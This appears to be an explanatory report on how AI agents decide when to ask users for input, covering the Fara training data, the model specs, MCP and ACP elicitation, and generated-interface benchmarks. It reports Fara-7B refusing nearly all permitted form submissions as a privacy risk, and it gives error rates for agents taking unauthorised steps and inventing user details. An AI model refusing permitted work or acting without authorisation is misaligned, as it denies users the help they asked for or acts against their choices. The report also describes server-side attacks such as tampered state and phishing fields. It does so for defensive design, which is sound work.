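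These conditions combine to give eight kinds of task. "Please book me a flight" meets none of them, so the agent has to ask for the missing details on each page and then for permission to submit. If a user instead names a form, supplies a name, email address and phone number, picks "Technical Support" as the topic and tells the agent to submit, the request meets all the conditions and the agent should complete it without pausing.

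To produce the training examples, a larger model, GPT-5.4, filled in 133 real forms from Tally, an online form service. Another GPT-5.4 played the user, with invented personal details, and supplied missing information or permission when the agent asked. Automatic checks removed runs that were wrong or inefficient, or where the agent continued past a point at which it should have consulted the user. The remaining 8,505 runs averaged 27 steps, and the agent asked at least one question in 71% of them. Awadallah and colleagues used 8,079 of the runs for training and kept the other 426 for testing.

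In one of these runs, a user called Amanda Foster asks the agent to submit a partly anonymous performance review of Olga Petrova, with "Meets expectations" for everything except Innovation, which gets "Unacceptable". After entering this, the agent reaches a required question about what Petrova could do better, which Foster hasn't answered. The agent asks Foster for the exact comment, although a language model could easily write a plausible one from the ratings. An invented comment would give Petrova criticism that her reviewer never made, and an estimate of how a mistake would harm Foster would leave out this harm to Petrova. The agent enters Foster's comment word for word and submits the form without asking for permission again, because she had already given it in her request.

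The gain was measured on forms where the user had given permission and every necessary detail. Fara-7B completed none of these. It refused nearly all of them as a privacy risk, even when its standing instructions explained when to stop and when to continue. A model trained on the new examples completed about 80%. The improvement is large, but it concerns only unnecessary refusals. It doesn't show whether the model asks when a detail is missing, because an agent that never asked could also do well on these forms.

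Evidence about the opposite mistake is thinner. Awadallah and colleagues report that the new models stop before unauthorised irreversible steps about as often as Fara-7B did, but they give no figure, and they publish no score for forms with a missing value. The largest Fara-1.5 model succeeded on 72.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on popular websites, but that result doesn't measure this mistake because the agent had no user to consult. Whenever it asked a question, the test software returned the same instruction to carry on without making anything up or taking an unauthorised step.

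Awadallah and colleagues also classified the errors on WebTailBench, their own set of web tasks. Three of their categories concern asking too little or too much, and the table gives each one's share in per cent.

| Model | Took an unauthorised step | Made up an action or the user's details | Stopped despite having permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-1.5, 4 billion parameters | 3.0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Fara-1.5, 9 billion parameters | 2.8 | 3.9 | 0 |
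| Fara-1.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

These are probably shares of the runs that contained some error, not of all runs. Counted the same way on another test, two thirds of the largest Fara-1.5 model's runs had an execution error, even though the model completed 89% of the tasks. Larger models less often act without permission or invent things. The zeros in the last column are weak evidence that agents don't ask too much, because the test could hardly have caught one that did. The automatic reply sent it straight back to work. GPT-5.4 had no way to ask, since the researchers had removed its tool for asking.

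A fairer test would use each task twice, once with a necessary value missing and once with it present, and measure how often the agent fails to ask in the first version and asks needlessly in the second. An agent that always asks would make no errors in the first version and err every time in the second, so a single accuracy figure can't replace the two rates.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

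Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both documents cover this choice. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company asks for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address, combined with faithfulness to what people intend. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand someone's intentions and preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That supports filling in arguments from records before asking.

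In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old. He summarizes it as saying that a model facing an ambiguous question should cover the possible readings if it can, and should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. One passage he quotes uses the example of someone about to send an angry email. The model may point out what the sender might regret, but it must not treat its prediction of what someone will eventually decide as a decision already made, even if it is 99.99% sure.

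The earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) dealt with asking in a list of risks. One example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI wanted the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The October revision replaced that list. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. Mowshowitz notes that control of side effects is now a user-level principle, which means a user can explicitly override it.

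Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It says that Claude, the company's model, should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity" and otherwise avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. The document's list of overcautious behavior includes checking in or asking clarifying questions more than necessary on simple agentic tasks. It also warns against severe or irreversible harm, even when someone has asked for the action that would cause it.

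The two companies agree on most of this. Both expect a model to infer ordinary details and to ask when it can't tell what someone wants, and both leave the final choice to the user. Anthropic is more explicit about the drawbacks of asking too often. OpenAI puts more weight on side effects and regret, so its model may have a reason to check even when the request is clear.

Neither company gives a threshold. In terms of the expected-cost rule, "genuine ambiguity" means that p is low, a concern with side effects means that L may be high, and Anthropic's complaint about needless questions means that c isn't zero. The model still has to estimate all three. Examples could help with borderline cases, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The decision is easy when there are two morning flights and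 the ticket is non-refundable, but harder when the agent is nearly sure which flight Dana wants and knows she is in the middle of a presentation.

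## How a request for input is written, delivered and answered

Both the agent's model and the servers it calls can request input from Dana. The server that books her flight, for example, may need a value only she can supply. Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a standard way for servers to request such input, called elicitation. MCP gives the example of a travel booking server that needs a seat preference, a room type or a contact number before it can finish.

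The tool's developer could make the seat preference an ordinary argument instead. The model would then have to supply a value before calling the tool, and it might guess. Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, a guide from a company that hosts such servers, recommends ordinary arguments for anything known before the call and elicitation for missing information the server discovers during it. A server may also have reason to ask when nothing is missing. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, quoted in Model Context Protocol (2026), wants the company's tools to check with the user before they create a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data. When the server asks the user itself, it doesn't depend on the model to judge whether a question is needed.

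### From the tool call to the booking

Suppose a travel company's server has a tool called reserve_flight, which takes only a flight number. Dana's agent calls it with the number of the 8:10. That flight runs every day, and the fare depends on the cabin and the luggage, so the server needs three more details. Two pages of the specification dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, set out what happens next:

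1. The client sends the tool call, along with a note of which kinds of question it can show.
2. The server returns a result marked "input_required". It contains a message for Dana, a schema for her answer and, if the server wants one, a piece of text called the request state. The first call is now over.
3. The client draws a form from the schema and shows Dana which server is asking.
4. Dana fills in the form, looks it over and submits it.
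5. The client makes the same tool call again under a new number, attaching her answers and an exact copy of the request state.
6. The server checks the answers. It then reserves the flight, or sends another request if something is still missing.

The schema for Dana's flight could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "seat_class": {
      "type": "string",
      "title": "Seat class",
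      "enum": ["economy", "premium", "business"]
    },
    "bags": {
      "type": "integer",
      "title": "Checked bags",
      "minimum": 0,
      "maximum": 3
    },
    "travel_date": {
      "type": "string",
      "title": "Date of travel",
      "format": "date"
    }
  },
  "required": ["seat_class", "bags", "travel_date"]
}
```

A client would probably show the first field as a menu, the second as a number box and the third as a calendar. If Dana chooses economy, one bag and 12 January, the client returns a valid answer:

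```json
{
  "action": "accept",
  "content": {
    "seat_class": "economy",
    "bags": 1,
    "travel_date": "2027-01-12"
  }
}
```

This answer is invalid in all three fields:

```json
{
  "action": "accept",
  "content": {
    "seat_class": "the cheap one",
    "bags": "one",
    "travel_date": "12/01/2027"
  }
}
```

"The cheap one" isn't one of the listed options, "one" is a word where the schema requires a number, and the date, 12/01/2027, should start with the year. A British reader would take that date as 12 January and an American as 1 December, so rejecting it prevents a mistake. The client should check the answer before sending it, and the server should check it again because it has no control over the client.

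An answer can fit the schema and still be wrong. If Dana taps 13 January by accident, the form will accept it. It would also accept 12 January 2026, because the schema can require a date but can't set the earliest one allowed. The server has to apply that rule when the answer comes back. *input_required*, a Model Context Protocol manual page for programmers building servers in TypeScript, describes how. The server keeps a stricter schema than the one it sends and checks each answer against the stricter one.

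The main advantage over chat comes in the fifth step, where the client can copy Dana's answers from the form into the repeated call. The model doesn't have to interpret the answers, remember them or write them out again, which is the work where models in the multi-turn experiments lost much of their accuracy. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the client in MCP's Python toolkit repeats the call automatically, and the code that made the original call receives only the final result.

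The specification doesn't guarantee this advantage, though, because it lets each client choose how to present a request. A voice assistant could read the questions aloud and have a model fill in the fields from what Dana says. The schema would still reject "the cheap one" as an answer, but if the model misheard the date, the schema would accept the wrong date as long as it was in the correct format.

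### What the server remembers

A large service runs on many interchangeable machines, so the repeated call may reach a machine that has no record of Dana or her flight. The first machine can put whatever the next one will need, such as the fare it quoted, in the request state. The client returns this text without reading or changing it.

Since the state passes through the client, a dishonest client could change a $450 fare to $45. Servers must treat the returned state as if an attacker had written it. If the state affects what the server does, the server must protect it with a cryptographic check that reveals any change. The specification also recommends that the state identify the user and the original request, and that it expire soon. In the TypeScript manual's example, the state lasts ten minutes, and the server rejects any later reply.

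These checks don't stop the same valid answer from arriving twice, for example because a client lost its connection and tried again. To avoid reserving two seats, a server has to keep its own record of which answers it has already used.

The server also uses the state to link questions that it has to ask in order. A repeated call contains only the latest answers, so anything Dana entered in an earlier form must be included in the state. In an example from the TypeScript manual, a server asks whether to wipe a cache (a store of temporary data), then asks which part. The server should write "confirmed" into the state only after the person has confirmed. If it wrote it when sending the first question, a client could return that state and reach the second question without anyone having confirmed.

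### What a flat form leaves out

MCP's schemas are flat, meaning no field can contain other fields. Each field holds text, a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list, and a list may allow several choices. Text fields can have a minimum and maximum length and one of four formats: an email address, a web address, a date, or a date with a time. Any field can have a default value, which clients that support defaults should fill in beforehand.

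The limit is meant to ensure that any client can show a form from any server. A phone app can stack these fields, and a text-only terminal can prompt for them one line at a time. Nested lists and branching questions would be much harder to support in either. The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification justifies the limit as a way to make clients easier to build. Later versions cite the user's experience instead.

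The limit affects ordinary bookings. Suppose Dana travels with two colleagues. The natural way to record the group is a list of passengers, each with a name, a date of birth and a number of bags, but a flat schema can't express such a list. The server could create separate fields for each passenger if the number of travellers is already known. Otherwise it has to request the number in one form and the passengers' details in a second.

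The form also can't make one field depend on another. It can't hide the return date when the traveller wants a one-way ticket, or require that date to fall after the departure. It can require a booking reference to be six characters long, but not to follow a particular pattern of letters and digits. The server can check the answers afterwards and ask again, but then Dana discovers a mistake only after submitting the form. A seat map on which she could tap 14C needs a richer interface than a flat form.

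A single "input_required" result can hold several requests, and the TypeScript manual advises servers to ask for everything still missing in the same round. This fits the earlier argument for batching questions whose answers don't affect one another.

### Accept, decline, cancel and silence

A client can report three actions. Accept means the person submitted the form, decline means they explicitly refused, and cancel means they closed it without choosing. A request can also end with no report or with an error. The table gives a sensible response to each outcome for a server about to reserve Dana's flight.

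| What happens | What the server receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Dana submits the form | Accept, with her answers | Check the answers, then reserve the flight |
| Dana presses "No" | Decline | Reserve nothing, and perhaps offer alternatives |
| Dana closes the form | Cancel | Reserve nothing, and perhaps ask again later |
| Dana never responds | Nothing | Reserve nothing |
| The client can't show the form | An error | Reserve nothing, and find another way to ask |

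A server that treats a cancel as a refusal will sometimes act on a decision the user didn't make. Dana may accidentally tap outside the form, and the specification also counts a browser that fails to load as a cancel. If the server then reports that she turned down the 8:10, the agent may book the 6:05 or tell the client's office that she isn't coming.

An example in the TypeScript manual shows how easily this happens. A server asks a person to confirm a software release and returns the message "Tagging cancelled by the operator" if the reply is either decline or cancel. Stopping is the safe choice in both cases, but a model that reads the message will treat this as the operator's decision, even if a window failed to open.

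The opposite mistake is to keep asking someone who has refused. The sample server in the Python manual asks which region a database should be in, and asks again whenever the reply contains no region. A person who declines would see the same question repeatedly until the client stopped, by default after ten rounds. The specification allows a server to ask repeatedly, but if programmers copy this short sample into a real product, the product could keep questioning people who have clearly refused.

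Treating silence as consent is worse because it can cost money. Suppose the form defaults to economy and no bags, and Dana doesn't respond. A badly designed client could wait five minutes, send the defaults and report "accept". The server would buy a ticket, and its records would show that she had agreed. According to Vercel, forms in Goose, an open-source agent, time out after five minutes. A client needs some rule for when this happens. Of the three actions, "cancel" comes closest to describing it, because Dana hasn't made a choice.

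The July 2026 design makes this mistake less likely on the server's side. The first call has already ended, so if the client never repeats it, the server has no new instruction to act on. The specification also tells servers not to assume that a client will answer.

A server can also misread the answer to a yes-or-no field. If the form asks "Do you agree to pay $450?" and Dana selects "No" before pressing "Submit", the client reports "accept" because she submitted the form. Her refusal is in the content, so a server that reads only the action will charge her.

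Even an "accept" with the right content doesn't prove that a person answered. Model Context Protocol's *elicitation*, another part of the Python documentation, notes that a client which is itself an agent may ask the user or generate a response automatically. An automatic response is reasonable if the server wants a seat preference the agent already knows. But the server can't tell from the reply alone whether the user or the agent answered, so it needs stronger evidence when it matters that Dana herself agreed, as with a payment.

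### Keeping secrets away from the client and the model

Servers must not use a form to ask for passwords, access tokens, payment credentials or API keys, which are strings of characters that give a program access to an account. They may ask for a name, an email address or a username, as long as the person can review the answer and refuse to send it.

Form data passes through the client, which may log it and may add it to the text the model reads. If Dana's seat preference leaks, it does her little harm, but someone who steals her card number can spend her money.

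For these secrets, the server must use the second kind of request, called URL mode, which sends a message and a web address instead of a schema. The client must show Dana the full address and ask whether to open it, and must not load the page in advance. If she agrees, the client must open the page in a way that prevents both itself and the model from reading the page or what she types. On an iPhone, for example, the specification lists Apple's SFSafariViewController as suitable and WKWebView as unsuitable.

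Dana enters her card details on a secure page run by the travel company. The company's server stores them under her identity and uses them in later calls, while the client learns only that she agreed to open the page. The server can also use URL mode to send her to another company's sign-in page, such as an airline's, to connect her frequent-flyer account. The airline then gives the server a token for her account, which the server must never pass to the client.

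A dishonest server can break the rule against requesting secrets in forms. It could label an ordinary text field "Card number", and the schema has no special type for secrets that would alert the client. The rule still helps because no legitimate server should send such a form, so a person who sees a password field in a form has good reason to decline. A client could also warn her about the field.

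In URL mode, "accept" means only that Dana agreed to open the page, and the client may send it before she has entered any payment details. Suppose she opens the payment page, sees the total and closes it. The server has still received an "accept". If the server treats this as payment, it will issue a ticket nobody has paid for. It has to check its own records to see whether she finished, then either complete the call or return another "input_required" result. Since the client receives no report of what happened on the page, it should give Dana a button to retry or cancel.

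The server must also check who opened the page, because anyone can forward a web address. Suppose one customer starts a request to connect an airline account, and a different customer opens the link and signs in. If the server checks only who started the request, it will attach the second customer's airline account to the first customer's profile. An attacker could use this to take over another person's account.

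To prevent this, the server can compare the user signed in on the page with the user whose client made the tool call, and continue only if they match. It must not accept a name or email address from the client without verifying it. The web address must not contain personal data or sign in whoever opens it. Pages that imitate a familiar site remain a risk, so clients should highlight the domain name and warn about suspicious addresses.

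The identity check also blocks some honest uses. If Dana forwards the link to a colleague in finance who holds the company card, the server should reject the colleague. The colleague needs a separate request in their own name.

### Three versions in thirteen months

Form mode first appeared in the June 2025 specification. It was only for non-sensitive information, so servers had no standard way to ask for a password or a payment. Barbettini and Dawson proposed URL mode to fill that gap, and it became part of the specification in November 2025.

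In both versions, the server sent its question to the client as a new request while the original tool call waited. The connection had to stay open until the person answered, which was awkward for services that keep no record between calls. Parameshwaran says this is why Supabase couldn't easily add elicitation, though it was on the company's roadmap. The July 2026 version replaced the open connection with the return-and-repeat exchange used in Dana's booking.

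The same version turned an earlier recommendation into a requirement that a server ask for input only while it is handling a request from the client. Every question can therefore be traced to something the user or the agent started, and "a user is never prompted out of nowhere" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A travel server may not send Dana an unprompted form to sell her an upgrade, although it could still ask about the upgrade during a booking she has begun.

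The redesign broke compatibility with older software. The TypeScript toolkit translates new-style requests for older clients by default. In the Python toolkit, a server that returns an "input_required" result to an older client causes an error, so the server's author has to check the version first. The redesign also removed URL mode's notice that the person had finished on the separate page, so a client now has to repeat the call to check.

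Support varied by client in August 2026. Vercel compiled this list from the clients' documentation, release notes and source code. It includes one of Vercel's own products.

| Client | Forms | URL mode |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Codex | Yes | Yes |
| Cloudflare Agents SDK | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code | Yes | Documented, with an unresolved report that it fails |
| Cursor | Yes | Not documented |
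| GitHub Copilot CLI | Yes | Not documented |
| Goose | Yes | No |
| Vercel AI SDK | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | No | No |
| Claude.ai | No | No |

Nearly all of these are tools for programmers. The one general-purpose chat application on the list, Claude.ai, supported neither mode, so someone like Dana was less likely than a software developer to see an MCP form. This may have changed since then. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support for the new specification was coming to Claude products, though it didn't mention elicitation specifically. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server*, a guide for people who write plugins for ChatGPT and Codex, recommends elicitation for structured details missing from the original call and warns against using it to collect secrets.

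A server must not send a kind of request that the client hasn't declared it can handle, so it can't assume that a form will appear. If the client doesn't support forms, the server can refuse the call, or its author can offer a version of the tool that takes the cabin, bags and date as ordinary arguments. With that version, the model has to ask Dana for these details in chat, which can introduce errors. If the client lacks URL mode and the server needs a password, asking for it through a form or in chat would expose it.

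### When the agent asks the question itself

In MCP, the question comes from a tool's server. A coding agent often has its own questions, such as whether to change the test database or the live one. Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard for communication between code editors and coding agents, lets the agent send a form directly to the editor. It adapts MCP's design, with the same two modes, the same three actions and similar flat schemas. Agent Client Protocol (2026) declared the feature stable in July 2026. The protocol's second version is still a preview, so developers can build on it but it may change. The first version remains in use.

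ACP is stricter than MCP in several places. An editor has to name each mode it supports, whereas in MCP an empty declaration counts as support for forms. If the editor can't display a form, it must return an error, because "decline" and "cancel" would report a choice that the user never made. An agent that receives an action it doesn't recognise must treat it as "cancel". If an agent needs a secret but the editor doesn't support URL mode, ACP explicitly forbids the agent to use a form instead. The agent has to find another safe method or let the operation fail.

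ACP also kept the completion notice that MCP dropped. The agent and the editor stay connected, so the agent can tell the editor when the user has finished on the separate page. The notice is optional and may never arrive, so the editor should still let the user retry or cancel.

The second version of the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) covers what an editor should show while the agent waits. An agent that can't continue without the user should report the state "requires_action", but if it can work on other parts of the task, it stays in the state "running". When a developer stops the task while a form is open, the agent must withdraw the form if only the stopped work needed it. Once the task has stopped, a late answer shouldn't restart it. Otherwise, a developer who changed their mind about altering the live database could restart the job by closing an old form.

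Some coding agents also have a built-in tool for asking multiple-choice questions, such as AskUserQuestion in Claude Code. The model calls it like any other tool, passing a question and a few possible answers as arguments, and receives the person's choice as the result.

The important difference from an MCP form is that the model writes the question. For an MCP form, a travel company's programmers can write "Which cabin?" once, test the wording and list the cabins the company sells. A model may leave out premium economy or offer a first-class cabin the aircraft doesn't have. It can also reword a question in a way that changes the answer, as in the bank's question about authorising a payment. The user's choice then goes back to the model, which still has to put the right value into the next tool call.

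In exchange, the model can ask questions that no server's author could have foreseen. Before it calls any booking tool, it might ask Dana whether "get me there for the client meeting" means landing before the meeting starts or landing early enough to collect the car as well. No travel server would have a field for that, because the answer determines which flights the agent should search for.

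## Interfaces that the agent generates for the task

A model can write both its questions and the controls for answering them. For a single request, it can generate a form or small application that the client discards after use. This interface can include controls that MCP's flat forms can't, such as a seat map. But the model designs it instead of a design team, and nobody tests it before the user sees it.

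Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research built a system for this called GenUI-Harness, which they describe in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). (A harness is the software around a model that runs its tool calls and manages its exchanges with the user.) It divides the work between two agents. If Dana wrote "Move my flight home to a later one", they would proceed as follows:

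1. The Tool Agent works out which operation she wants and searches the airline's records, in up to five rounds of read-only calls. It finds her booking, her profile and the later flights.
2. The GUI Coder Agent reads her request and the search results. It works out which arguments the records already settle, which have a known set of options, and which only Dana can supply. It then writes the code for a web page with a control for each open argument, such as a list of the flights it found, with their times and fares.
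3. Dana makes her choices and submits the page, which returns them as named values.
4. The Tool Agent looks up anything still missing, in up to five more rounds, and makes the one tool call that changes her booking.

Because the search comes first, Dana chooses among flights that exist, and each option can include the identifier that the booking system needs. She also answers everything at once, which should avoid much of the drop in performance that occurs when models receive details over several turns. But the coder can ask only once. If it leaves out a field, the Tool Agent has to find the value in the records or guess. The Tool Agent is also a language model, so it can still miscopy an answer into the final call.

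### Scores on simulated bookings

To test the system, the researchers built UI-TAU Bench, a set of 1,000 tasks in ten areas, including flights, hotels, bank accounts, medical appointments and car hire. A smaller version, Lite, has 300 tasks. The tasks run on small databases based on public data, with 786 records in total.

For each task, Claude Opus 5 searched the records, composed a complete correct action, and then wrote a request that omitted some of the action's arguments. The request always omits internal identifiers, such as a booking number, and usually two to five other arguments. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, simulates the user. It has access to the correct action and writes a script that operates the generated page in a browser. A run succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as the correct action would have left it.

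The main experiment compares GenUI-Harness with three text-based systems, smolagents, mini-swe-agent and Pi. All four used the same tasks, tools and nine models, and the simulated user answered the text-based systems in words. The table gives the percentage of Lite tasks that each combination of system and model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | GenUI-Harness | smolagents | mini-swe-agent | Pi |
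|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.33 | 10.67 | 11.67 | 13.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54.33 | 51.67 | 43.33 | 43.33 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 47.33 | 43.67 | 36.33 | 38.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.67 | 30.00 | 50.00 | 40.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.67 | 49.33 | 42.00 | 40.67 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 56.00 | 48.33 | 43.33 | 42.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.00 | 35.67 | 35.67 | 35.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.33 | 48.00 | 47.67 | 40.67 |
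| Claude Opus 5 | 46.67 | 44.67 | 40.00 | 43.33 |

On average, GenUI-Harness scored 4.48 points higher than smolagents, 5.81 higher than mini-swe-agent and 7.15 higher than Pi. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over smolagents is 2.4 to 6.6 points, but this accounts only for the choice of tasks, not the choice of models. Much of that lead comes from one model, gpt-oss-120b, with which GenUI-Harness beat smolagents by almost 18 points. Its average lead with the other eight models was 2.8 points.

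Generated interfaces did worse in four of the 27 comparisons. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored lower with GenUI-Harness than with any of the text-based systems, perhaps because it finds writing a working page harder than writing a question. gpt-oss-120b did slightly better with mini-swe-agent than with GenUI-Harness.

Counting the best of three attempts also makes every system look more dependable than it is, since Dana wants her flight changed correctly the first time. Averaged over all attempts, Claude Opus 5 with GenUI-Harness succeeded 31.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 35.7%, the highest of the nine. Six open-weight models each made one attempt at the full 1,000 tasks. GenUI-Harness came first with five, and its best score was 37.7%.

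These results compare whole systems, as *When Interfaces Speak* acknowledges. GenUI-Harness splits the work between two agents and searches the records before asking anything, while the other three systems use their own procedures. A text-based system that searched the same way and then listed the same options in a single message might do just as well.

Another experiment tested how much the quality of the page matters. The researchers kept each model's search results and let the same model take the final action, but had a coder trained for the job write the page. Average success rose by 2.4 to 8.8 points for all five models tested. Claude Opus 5, for example, went from 31.6% to 40.3%. A better page helps, but this doesn't show that a page works better than a well-written message.

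### Training a small model to write the page

The trained coder and Tool Agent are separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, the model that did worst in the table. Both learned from successful runs by DeepSeek V4 Flash on databases that don't appear in the benchmark.

The coder then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several versions of an answer and learns to favour those that score well. A language model scored each page from its code and a text outline of its controls, because completing the whole task for every version would have been too expensive. This model could give high scores to pages that looked right but couldn't submit what the user wanted. Claude Opus 5 therefore compared the scores with the outcomes of a sample of complete runs, and revised the scoring rules twice.

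Under the final rules, a page that doesn't load, or that is almost empty, gets at most 0.15. For any other page, the score is

0.20 + 0.80 × Q × A

Q is the judge's rating, from 0 to 1. Supporting the same functions as a page that worked and having all the necessary features each count for 35% of it. Correct code and a good match with the request each count for 15%. A starts at 1 and falls to as little as 0.5 if the controls are badly labelled. A page with a Q of 0.8 and no labelling faults therefore scores 0.84 overall.

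After training, the pair of small models completed 58.00% of the Lite tasks in at least one of three attempts, up from 9.33%. This is higher than any score in the table, including the 46.67% scored by Claude Opus 5, a far larger model. Averaged over all attempts, success rose from 3.2% to 27.7% after the first stage, in which the models imitated successful runs, and to 36.0% after reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from the first stage.

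Unlike the larger models, though, the small ones had been trained on this exact routine. Their average over all attempts, 36.0%, is also barely above Claude Sonnet 4.6's 35.7%. DeepSeek V4 Flash simulated the user both in the benchmark and in the runs that guided the scoring rules, so the coder may partly have learned to write pages that suit this simulated user.

### Fewer rounds, on pages that worked

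The researchers also had six human reviewers test the interfaces on 100 tasks. For each task, three reviewers used a generated page and the other three used a text version of the same page. Reviewers needed an average of 1.2 rounds to finish a task with the page and 3.4 with text, where a round is one message or submission and the agent's reply.

All 100 tasks came from a pool in which four models had each produced a working page in all three attempts, so the survey leaves out broken pages, which were common in the main experiment. The number of rounds is also a poor measure of effort, because a submission counts as one round even if it involves ten fields. The reviewers' times would have been more informative, but the study doesn't report them. On 85 of the 100 tasks, at least two of the three reviewers found the wait for the page acceptable.

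### Controls that could not express the answer

The researchers looked for the causes of failure in 1,200 runs, 300 each from DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 and the trained small models. Of the 800 runs that failed, 416 (52.0%) stopped because the simulated user never managed a valid interaction with the page. In another 356 (44.5%), the agent called the right tool but used the wrong arguments or left the database in the wrong state. The tool rejected the call in the other 28. No run failed because the agent chose the wrong tool, so nearly all the failures came from problems getting the user's values into the call.

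The trained models produced unusable pages more often than Claude Opus 5, with no valid interaction in 41% of their runs compared with 27%. But when the interaction worked, they completed the task 61% of the time, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 5.

In one of the failures, the user wanted to select two hotels. The coder had written a radio group, a set of round buttons that allows only one choice, so the user could not select both. A client might catch this mistake automatically. If the tool's schema defines an argument as a list, a control that allows only one value is probably wrong.

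In another, the user needed a premium economy seat, but the page showed "Economy" in a cabin field that couldn't be changed. The submission contained the wrong cabin even though the user's goal was clear, and the value would have passed a schema check. If this happened to Dana, the airline's records would show that she had submitted the form with that cabin. In chat, she could have corrected it by replying "No, premium economy."

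GenUI-Harness is meant to show values it has already settled as context, or prefill them, so that the user can concentrate on the rest. This saves time when the values are right, but if the agent has guessed a value and the field is locked, the user can't correct it. A menu with "Economy" preselected would be just as quick for someone who wanted economy, and would let everyone else change it.

These cases show how a page can go wrong, but not how often each fault occurs. The researchers read only 64 failed runs closely and did not extrapolate from them. When a run ended without a valid interaction, the simulated user's script could also have been at fault. Some runs failed over the order of a list or the wording of a comment because the database had to match exactly. But the simulated user could read the page's source code, which may have helped it with controls that would confuse a person.

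Some controls also had labels that the script couldn't use. Screen readers, which read a page aloud for blind users, depend on the same kind of label, so a blind user would probably get stuck on some of these pages too.

### Code, components or a finished page

A model that writes code can build almost anything a web page can contain, such as a map of depots or a total that changes as Dana moves her dates. The client then has to run a program that nobody has reviewed. Google's *Introducing A2UI* warns that this may be a serious security risk, and offers a format in which the agent describes an interface instead of writing code for it.

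With A2UI, the agent can use only components from a catalogue that the client's developers have approved. A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025) provides a basic catalogue of 18, including text fields, date pickers, sliders and buttons, and companies can define their own. The agent sends a list of components along with a store of values called the data model. Each input is tied to a place in the data model, which changes on Dana's device as she fills in the form. The agent receives nothing until she presses a button, and the button's definition lists the values to send.

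Unlike MCP's flat forms, this format can repeat a group of fields for every passenger in a list, and can keep the submit button disabled until, for example, Dana has accepted the terms and given either an email address or a phone number.

Approved components can still make a bad form. This one offers two hotels:

```json
{
  "id": "hotel_picker",
  "component": "ChoicePicker",
  "variant": "mutuallyExclusive",
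  "options": [
    {"label": "Lakeside Hotel", "value": "H12"},
    {"label": "Station Hotel", "value": "H31"}
  ],
  "value": {"@path": "/trip/hotels"}
}
```

The component is in the catalogue, but "mutuallyExclusive" means that Dana can pick only one, just as with the radio group.

The agent also decides which values a button sends, and it can leave some out by mistake. The specification's sample contact form has fields for a name, an email address and a phone number, but its submit button sends only the form's identifier, a time and whether the person wants a newsletter. A setting that would send the whole data model is off by default, and the sample doesn't turn it on, so an agent using this form would never receive the contact details.

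The model can also get the format wrong. According to an earlier version of the A2UI specification, the model is not strictly constrained to the schema as it writes, so other software has to check the output and either repair it or prompt the model to try again.

Google Cloud says the catalogue prevents a remote agent from injecting code or stealing credentials through a component. The design does prevent code injection, but an agent could still steal credentials. It writes the labels of its text fields, so it could ask for Dana's airline password in one, just as a dishonest MCP server could. A stricter catalogue would reduce this risk.

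MCP Apps, an extension that Model Context Protocol (2026) launched in January, leaves the design to the people who run the server. A tool points to a finished page of HTML and JavaScript, and the client displays it when the model calls the tool. The page runs in a sandboxed iframe, which isolates it from the rest of the application. It exchanges messages with the client and can call other tools only through the client. An airline could use this to provide a seat map that its designers had tested. If the client doesn't support MCP Apps, the tool should return text instead.

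The table compares the three approaches.

| | Model writes code | Model arranges components (A2UI) | Server supplies the page (MCP Apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Almost anything a web page can do | Any arrangement of what is in the catalogue | Only what the developers foresaw |
| Consistency | Can change with every request | Familiar components, but the arrangement can change | The same page each time |
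| Accessibility | Depends on the code of each new page | The client must pass labels to screen readers, though the agent may word them badly | Depends on the developers, who can test the page in advance |
| Safety | Unreviewed code, which needs isolation | No code from the agent, but it can ask for the wrong things | The server's code runs in isolation, but it can ask for the wrong things |

For a routine booking, a tested page or a catalogue seems better, because the fields are predictable and mistakes cost money. Generated code makes more sense for comparing or exploring options, when Dana will confirm the final values somewhere else. Developers can also combine the approaches. A2UI lets them add their own components to the catalogue, including a sandboxed frame for existing content.

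### What users made of them

Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested *DuetUI*, an interface that keeps changing as people use it. It builds its pages from a standard library of components and treats each click as information about what the user wants. If someone planning a trip filters the accommodation for bed and breakfasts, the agent fetches matching places and may rearrange the page to suit them.

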